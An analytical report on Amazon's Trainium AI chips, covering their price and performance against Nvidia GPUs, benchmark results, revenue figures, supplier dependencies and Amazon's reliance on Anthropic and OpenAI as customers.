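Nvidia's lead is smaller in bandwidth than in arithmetic. A GB200 needs an arithmetic intensity of about 312 operations per byte to stay busy, compared with 230 for Trainium2. Patel and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that Amazon's lower ratio might be the right choice because of mixture-of-experts models.

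With a batch of 256 tokens and parameters in BF16, an ordinary layer uses every parameter for every token, so the chip does 256 operations per byte read from memory. That is enough to keep Trainium2 busy, and nearly enough for a GB200. If the layer is split into 256 experts and each token goes to 8 of them, as in the large DeepSeek models, each expert receives only 8 tokens on average, and the chip does 8 operations per byte. Both chips then spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. The GB200 is 2.8 times as fast as Trainium2 in this case, rather than 3.75 times, and most of the extra computing capacity the buyer paid for goes unused.

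Rollouts have the same bottleneck because they are mostly text generation. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues considered Anthropic the most aggressive of the AI labs in scaling up reinforcement learning, and thought its plans depended more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic.

Whether Trainium2 is the better buy depends on the price. An UltraServer gives more bandwidth per dollar than an NVL72 if the NVL72 costs more than 3.1 times as much, but it gives more arithmetic per dollar only if the NVL72 costs more than 4.2 times as much. If the NVL72 costs 3.5 times as much, for example, the UltraServer gives 13% more bandwidth per dollar and 17% less arithmetic.

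SemiAnalysis keeps its cost tables behind a paywall, so most readers can't check the actual ratio. In the free part of the report, SemiAnalysis puts Nvidia well ahead on the cost of effective training compute and calls Trainium2 "highly competitive" on the cost of bandwidth and of generating tokens. These claims fit a ratio in or near this range.

*Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports a later SemiAnalysis estimate that a GB200 costs $1.86 per chip-hour to own. At that price, Trainium2 would have to cost less than about $0.67 an hour to beat the GB200 on cost per unit of memory bandwidth, and less than $0.50 to beat it on cost per unit of arithmetic throughput. Both thresholds would have been higher in 2025 if GB200s cost more to own then. Faisal gave no figure for Trainium2.

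Amazon might also have got more memory bandwidth out of the chip. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that some Trainium2 chips carried memory capable of 3.2 TB/s, but that AWS's firmware limited every chip to 2.9 TB/s. A year later, SemiAnalysis blamed the low speed on Samsung's memory, which it considered worse than competitors' memory. At 3.2 TB/s per chip, an UltraServer would provide more bandwidth per dollar than an NVL72 if the NVL72 cost more than 2.8 times as much.

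### Complaints from other customers

Smaller customers had a harder time with Trainium2 than Anthropic did. In 2025 Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents about complaints from AI startups. According to Telecom Live's summary of the report, *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s*, the language-model developer Cohere found that Trainium1 and Trainium2 performed worse than Nvidia's H100. Access to Trainium2 was "extremely limited", and service disruptions were frequent. Amazon and Annapurna investigated the performance problems but made little progress. Stability AI, which makes image generators, also complained. Amazon said it was grateful for the feedback.

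Trainium2 was predictably slower than an H100, since its peak BF16 throughput is only about two thirds of the H100's. A slower chip can still be the better buy if it is cheap enough, so Cohere's result undermines Amazon's price claim only if it accounted for cost. The disruptions are harder to excuse. These complaints also fit SemiAnalysis's view of the software, because few startups can afford to write their own kernels.

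Large customers had been reluctant to use Amazon's chips even before Trainium2's general release. According to an earlier internal document that Entrepreneur described, AWS's largest customers used Trainium only 0.5% as much as Nvidia's GPUs, and Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip, 2.7% as much.

### The verdicts of 2026

In October 2026 Chen and Patel wrote that Trainium had "already proven itself" in inference, but called research training its long-standing weakness. A model in production changes slowly, so engineers have time to tune the software for it, while researchers constantly try new designs and need software that can handle them.

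The following month, SemiAnalysis published test results for Trainium3 on AgentX, a benchmark it had launched in August for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. The benchmark measures how efficiently a system serves coding agents, AI programs that work through a task in many steps. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) argued that older tests, with one prompt and one reply of fixed length, no longer resembled real traffic.

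SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* describes how the benchmark works. The firm recorded 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from users who had agreed to take part. It removed the text and code but kept the length and timing of each request, the passages that requests shared, and when an agent started helper agents. The benchmark fills the gaps with artificial text and replays the sessions for an hour at each setting, with different numbers of agents running at once. The median request has 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Because the text is artificial, the test measures speed but not the quality of the answers.

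*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) compared Trainium3 with other accelerators running GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model, in a 4-bit number format. It reported that Trainium3 did more work per dollar than every other accelerator except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin, at every output speed tested.

Press reports gave two very different sizes for its lead over the GB300, the successor to the GB200. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) has the 4% in its headline and "up to 2.28 times" the performance per dollar in its text, without explaining how the two fit together. The likely answer is in the costs. SemiAnalysis estimated $1.05 per chip-hour for Trainium3 and $2.31 for the GB300, which is 2.2 times as much. Dividing the performance-per-dollar figures that Faisal reported by 2.2 gives the approximate output per chip:

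| Output speed for each user | Trainium3's output per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Output per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 tokens a second | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 tokens a second | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| 250 tokens a second | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 tokens a second | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The 4% therefore looks like Trainium3's lead per chip at its best setting. At the other three settings, Trainium3 was level with the GB300 or up to 10% behind. Nearly all of its advantage came from its lower cost.

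That makes the cost estimates crucial, and they come from SemiAnalysis's own model. SemiAnalysis's *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* describes the $2.31 as the cost to a hyperscaler that owns the GPUs, so the result reflects Amazon's costs more than its customers' prices. But Trainium3 would still match or beat the GB300 at all four speeds even if its true cost were 1.9 times the estimate.

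Trainium3 was slower than the GB300 to start replying. EconoTimes reported that, at peak performance, nine in ten requests got their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300. Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results itself, and SemiAnalysis labelled them a preview that might change. Faisal cited Nvidia's own figures, according to which Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3.

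On 4 December 2026, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) wrote in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon "has finally proven itself". They presented this as fulfilling their firm's 2024 remark that Amazon was on its way to competitive chips. In the next paragraph of the 2024 article, the firm had judged Trainium2 unproven for training.

Xie and colleagues cited Trainium3's performance as proof, and little of that evidence applies to Trainium2. Compared with Trainium2, Trainium3 has twice the FP8 speed, 70% more memory bandwidth, 50% more memory and a scale-up network with switches. AWS claims three times the throughput per chip on OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. Amazon also added hardware support for 4-bit arithmetic with Trainium3, so Trainium2 couldn't have run the AgentX test the same way.

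## How far Trainium2 frees Amazon from Nvidia

Amazon can depend less on Nvidia by paying it less, by having other accelerators to rent out when GPUs are scarce, or by controlling the design of its own chips. It can do one of these without the others. For example, Amazon has designed several generations of Trainium and is still buying more GPUs than ever.

### Paying Nvidia less

In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported installing more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. Trainium3 began shipping only at the start of 2026, so most of the Trainium chips were probably Trainium2.

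Counting chips flatters Trainium, because one Trainium2 does much less work than one of Nvidia's recent GPUs. Suppose that half the new chips were Trainium2 and the other half were GB200s. Trainium2's share of the new BF16 arithmetic would then be:

667 ÷ (667 + 2,500) ≈ 21%

Trainium2 would account for 27% of the new memory bandwidth. If the other half were the older H200s, Trainium2 would account for 40% of the arithmetic and 38% of the bandwidth. Either way, Nvidia probably supplied most of the computing capacity that Amazon added that year.

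Amazon's orders from Nvidia have also grown. In early 2026 Amazon announced that it would deploy more than a million Nvidia GPUs, starting that year. In August it added another 2 million for 2027 and 2028, saying demand had exceeded its expectations. At the re:Invent conference in December, AWS chief executive Matt Garman said AWS had "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). AWS began renting out Vera Rubin GPUs the same day.

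Jassy said in October 2026 that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), which is about 2.25 million a year. At that pace, the 2 million GPUs would make up 44% of the accelerators Amazon installs in 2027 and 2028. Their share could be lower because Amazon plans to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than this year's $220 billion, but it shows no sign of phasing out Nvidia.

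Trainium2 may still have saved Amazon a lot of money. The 1.4 million chips it had delivered by February 2026 can do as much BF16 arithmetic as about 370,000 GB200s, and have as much memory bandwidth as about 510,000. Without Trainium2, Amazon would have had to buy those GPUs, at prices that include Nvidia's profit margin, or do without the capacity. So the chip has probably slowed the growth of Amazon's spending on Nvidia, but it hasn't reduced the total.

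Amazon alone can't decide how much it relies on Nvidia, because many AWS customers choose the chip themselves. A company whose software runs on CUDA will usually want to rent Nvidia GPUs, even if Trainium is cheaper per operation. Amazon's August agreement also includes 100,000 GPUs, with Nvidia's software, for classified US government work.

Amazon has more freedom with Bedrock, because AWS chooses the chip, and it runs most of the service's inference on Trainium. Benzinga's *Amazon's AI Chip Trainium2 Hits Multi-Billion Dollar Revenue Run Rate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Jassy credited Trainium2 with most of the Bedrock usage at more than 100,000 companies. Trainium2 was therefore probably handling most of Bedrock's workload at the time, though Trainium3 may have taken over some of it since. Bedrock's use of Trainium is the best evidence that Amazon can replace GPUs where it chooses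 the chip.

### What the chip revenue includes

Amazon's chip business passed an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026. By July it was above $25 billion, according to Schultz's *How Amazon became one of the world’s top chip companies*, an article on Amazon's own site. Both figures include Graviton processors and Nitro, the hardware that handles networking, storage and security in AWS servers.

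Neither figure shows how much Trainium2 earns. Jassy came closest to disclosing this in late 2025, when he called Trainium2 a "multibillion-dollar business" that had grown 150% in one quarter, as quoted in Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* (2025).

Jassy thinks even $20 billion understates the chip business. In remarks Amazon published from its April earnings call, he estimated that its run rate would be about $50 billion if it were a separate company selling that year's chips to AWS and others.

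The gap comes largely from the difference between selling and renting. Suppose a chip sells for $10,000 or rents for $3,000 a year over five years (invented figures). A chip company records $10,000 in the year of the sale, while AWS records at most $3,000 that year and $15,000 over the full five years. When production is growing quickly, selling therefore brings in much more revenue in the current year. Jassy's hypothetical also counts every chip AWS would have to buy, including those that now bring in no rent because Amazon uses them itself.

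This is a fair way to compare Amazon with Nvidia, which sells its chips. But the $50 billion depends on a hypothetical price that Amazon would mostly be charging itself. It also isn't a forecast, although some news reports have described it as the business's revenue "potential".

### A second source from the same factories

Trainium2 has helped Amazon most clearly with supply, giving it more than a million accelerators that didn't depend on how Nvidia divided its GPUs among customers. Jassy said in October 2026 that customers were "gobbling up" capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. When demand is that high, an extra accelerator is valuable even if it saves no money compared with a GPU, because the alternative may be no accelerator. Amazon has also arranged to offer fast inference on Bedrock using chips from Cerebras, another American company.

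However, Amazon and Nvidia depend on many of the same suppliers:

| Part | Trainium2 | Later generations | Does Nvidia share the dependency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC, N5 process | TSMC, 3 nm for Trainium3 | Yes |
| Packaging of chip and memory | TSMC | TSMC | Yes |
| HBM | Samsung | SK Hynix and Micron for Trainium3 | Yes |
| Circuits that drive the links | Licensed from outside firms | Licensed; Nvidia's NVLink in one planned version of Trainium4 | No, Nvidia designs its own |
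| Switch chips for the wider network | Broadcom and Marvell | Broadcom and Marvell | Mostly no, Nvidia makes its own |

TSMC, which makes both companies' chips, is the most serious dependency they share. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs use a refined version of the process used to make Trainium2, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 are both 3-nanometre chips. Trainium protects Amazon if Nvidia raises its prices, delays a product or favours other customers, but it gives little protection if TSMC runs short of capacity or an earthquake stops its factories.

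Amazon may have competed less with Nvidia for Trainium2's memory than for Trainium3's. Trainium2 used HBM from Samsung at a time when Nvidia was buying most of its HBM from SK Hynix. Trainium3 has faster memory, but Amazon had to compete with Nvidia more directly for it.

### Control of the design, and NVLink in Trainium4

Amazon had a great deal of control over Trainium2. Annapurna decided what the circuits would do, and Marvell and Alchip worked on the physical design and packaging. NeuronLink uses PCIe, a standard that many companies support, so Nvidia has no say in how Trainium2 chips connect to one another.

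Amazon plans to use more Nvidia technology in Trainium4. In December 2025 Nvidia announced that AWS's Trainium4, Graviton and Nitro chips would support NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' chips use Nvidia's scale-up links. According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon intended to use NVLink in only one version of Trainium4. In August 2026 Amazon said that Annapurna would also work with Nvidia's custom high-bandwidth memory, and described a shared rack design in which Trainium chips and GPUs could work side by side.

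Companies that adopt NVLink Fusion can also use Nvidia's racks, processors, optical switches, network cards and management software. Nvidia says this is cheaper and faster than developing a whole system alone, and that AWS is using Nvidia's network of suppliers and manufacturers.

Amazon has good reasons to accept. NVLink comes with proven switches, which Trainium2's direct wiring lacks, and Amazon could use the same racks for Trainium and for the millions of GPUs it is buying anyway. But Nvidia would supply technology for the links and possibly the memory, which largely determine how fast a large model runs, and could earn money from some Trainium systems as well as from GPUs.

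The announcements at re:Invent in December 2026 didn't settle whether the first Trainium4 systems will use NVLink. Garman expected the first Trainium4 UltraServers in the second half of 2027, which matches the 18 months Jassy had given in April. He promised ten times Trainium3's speed in 4-bit arithmetic, five times its memory bandwidth, twice its memory and twice its energy efficiency. A year earlier, the goal had been at least a sixfold improvement in performance, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). The remarks Haranas reported don't mention NVLink, so the August statement remains the best guide. It described what the technology would make possible but didn't promise it for the first Trainium4 systems. If the NVLink version goes ahead, it will depend on Nvidia more than Trainium2 does.

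### Dependence on Anthropic

Trainium2 also made Amazon heavily dependent on Anthropic, which uses around 70% of the chips. Jassy acknowledged in late 2025 that "a small number of very large customers" used Trainium, and expected to serve more customers with Trainium3.

Anthropic has also made deals with Amazon's competitors. It announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, and a month later it committed to buying $30 billion of Nvidia-based computing from Microsoft. Sean put Anthropic's minimum commitments to three cloud companies at $276 billion, including $110 billion, or about 40%, to Amazon. That minimum protects Amazon from losing Anthropic outright, but Anthropic could still place most of its future growth elsewhere if Trainium falls behind.

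By April 2026 Amazon had $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium, but they cover different generations, and some of the best-known chip deals aren't for Trainium at all:

| Customer | What it has agreed to or is using | Chips concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 5 GW; more than a million chips already in use | Trainium2 to Trainium4, with an option on later ones; the million are Trainium2 |
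| OpenAI | About 2 GW, starting in 2027 | Trainium3 and Trainium4 |
| Uber | A pilot project to train its models | Trainium3 |
| Meta | Tens of millions of processor cores | Graviton only |

Anthropic and OpenAI probably account for most of the $225 billion. Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion with AWS, and OpenAI had expanded its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years, although both agreements also cover services other than Trainium. If the two labs take all the capacity in the table, Anthropic will have 5 of the 7 GW, or 71%, which is about the same as its current share of Trainium2. OpenAI's arrival therefore does little to reduce Amazon's dependence on Anthropic.

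### The circular-investment objection

Amazon's investments in its customers make their demand harder to interpret. If Amazon pays $5 billion for a stake in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends that money renting Trainium chips, AWS reports $5 billion in revenue, but Amazon has in effect traded computing time for shares. That could be a good trade, but the revenue isn't evidence that anyone would have rented the chips without Amazon's investment.

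Amazon also records a profit when Anthropic's valuation rises. Its gains on the investment were $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter of 2026, when its net income totaled $30.3 billion. In the third quarter of 2025 they were $9.5 billion, according to Amazon's results a year later. These gains aren't part of AWS's revenue. If demand for Claude fell sharply, Amazon could lose money on its Anthropic shares and be left with unused chips at the same time.

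The objection is weaker for the later, larger contracts. Amazon's full investment would cover only 30% of Anthropic's minimum spending, so most of the money has to come from Anthropic's own customers and other investors.

OpenAI's choice to use 2 GW of Trainium capacity suggests that the chips are useful beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI competes with Anthropic and has other suppliers. But Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI as part of the same partnership, so, as with Anthropic, the investment may have influenced the choice. The capacity also starts arriving in 2027, after Trainium2 had largely sold out, so the deal is weak evidence about Trainium2 itself.

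Smaller customers provide a cleaner test, but the evidence from them is limited so far. Schultz lists Pinterest, the AI coding company Poolside and several other startups as users. Odyssey, which builds models that simulate the physical world, reportedly gets almost twice as much useful computing per dollar from Trainium as from the alternatives. The claim comes from Amazon's promotional article, which doesn't name the alternatives or the generation of Trainium.

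### Selling Trainium outside AWS

Until now, outside customers have had to rent Trainium from Amazon. Jassy said in October 2026 that customers kept asking to use it elsewhere and that Amazon intended to allow this in late 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on the earnings call. Xie and colleagues expect Trainium3 to be the first generation Amazon sells.

Amazon had already made this easier in December 2025 by moving Annapurna into a new division under Peter DeSantis, who reports directly to Jassy and not to the head of AWS. Xie and colleagues see a large opportunity because competing chip sellers charge high markups.

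Amazon plans to sell complete systems, not individual chips, and is testing them with the networks in other companies' data centres, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026). Ehsan (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* that important terms are still missing. A buyer would want to know the price, who repairs the systems and how long Amazon will support the software.

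Selling Trainium systems to other companies would test Amazon's price claim better than renting them out, because AWS sets the rental prices of both Trainium and GPUs. A company that bought a Trainium3 system for its own data center could compare the full price with Nvidia's, and would have to make the system work without AWS's network. Repeat orders from companies in which Amazon has no stake would be strong evidence that Trainium is competitive. They would also provide actual sale prices, whereas Jassy's $50 billion figure is hypothetical.

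The plan to sell Trainium chips could also leave Amazon needing more GPUs. Chen (2026), in *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*, linked TSMC's capacity to the decision to sell chips. If that capacity is limited, every Trainium system Amazon sells is one that AWS can't rent out, and AWS may have to fill the gap with Nvidia's chips.
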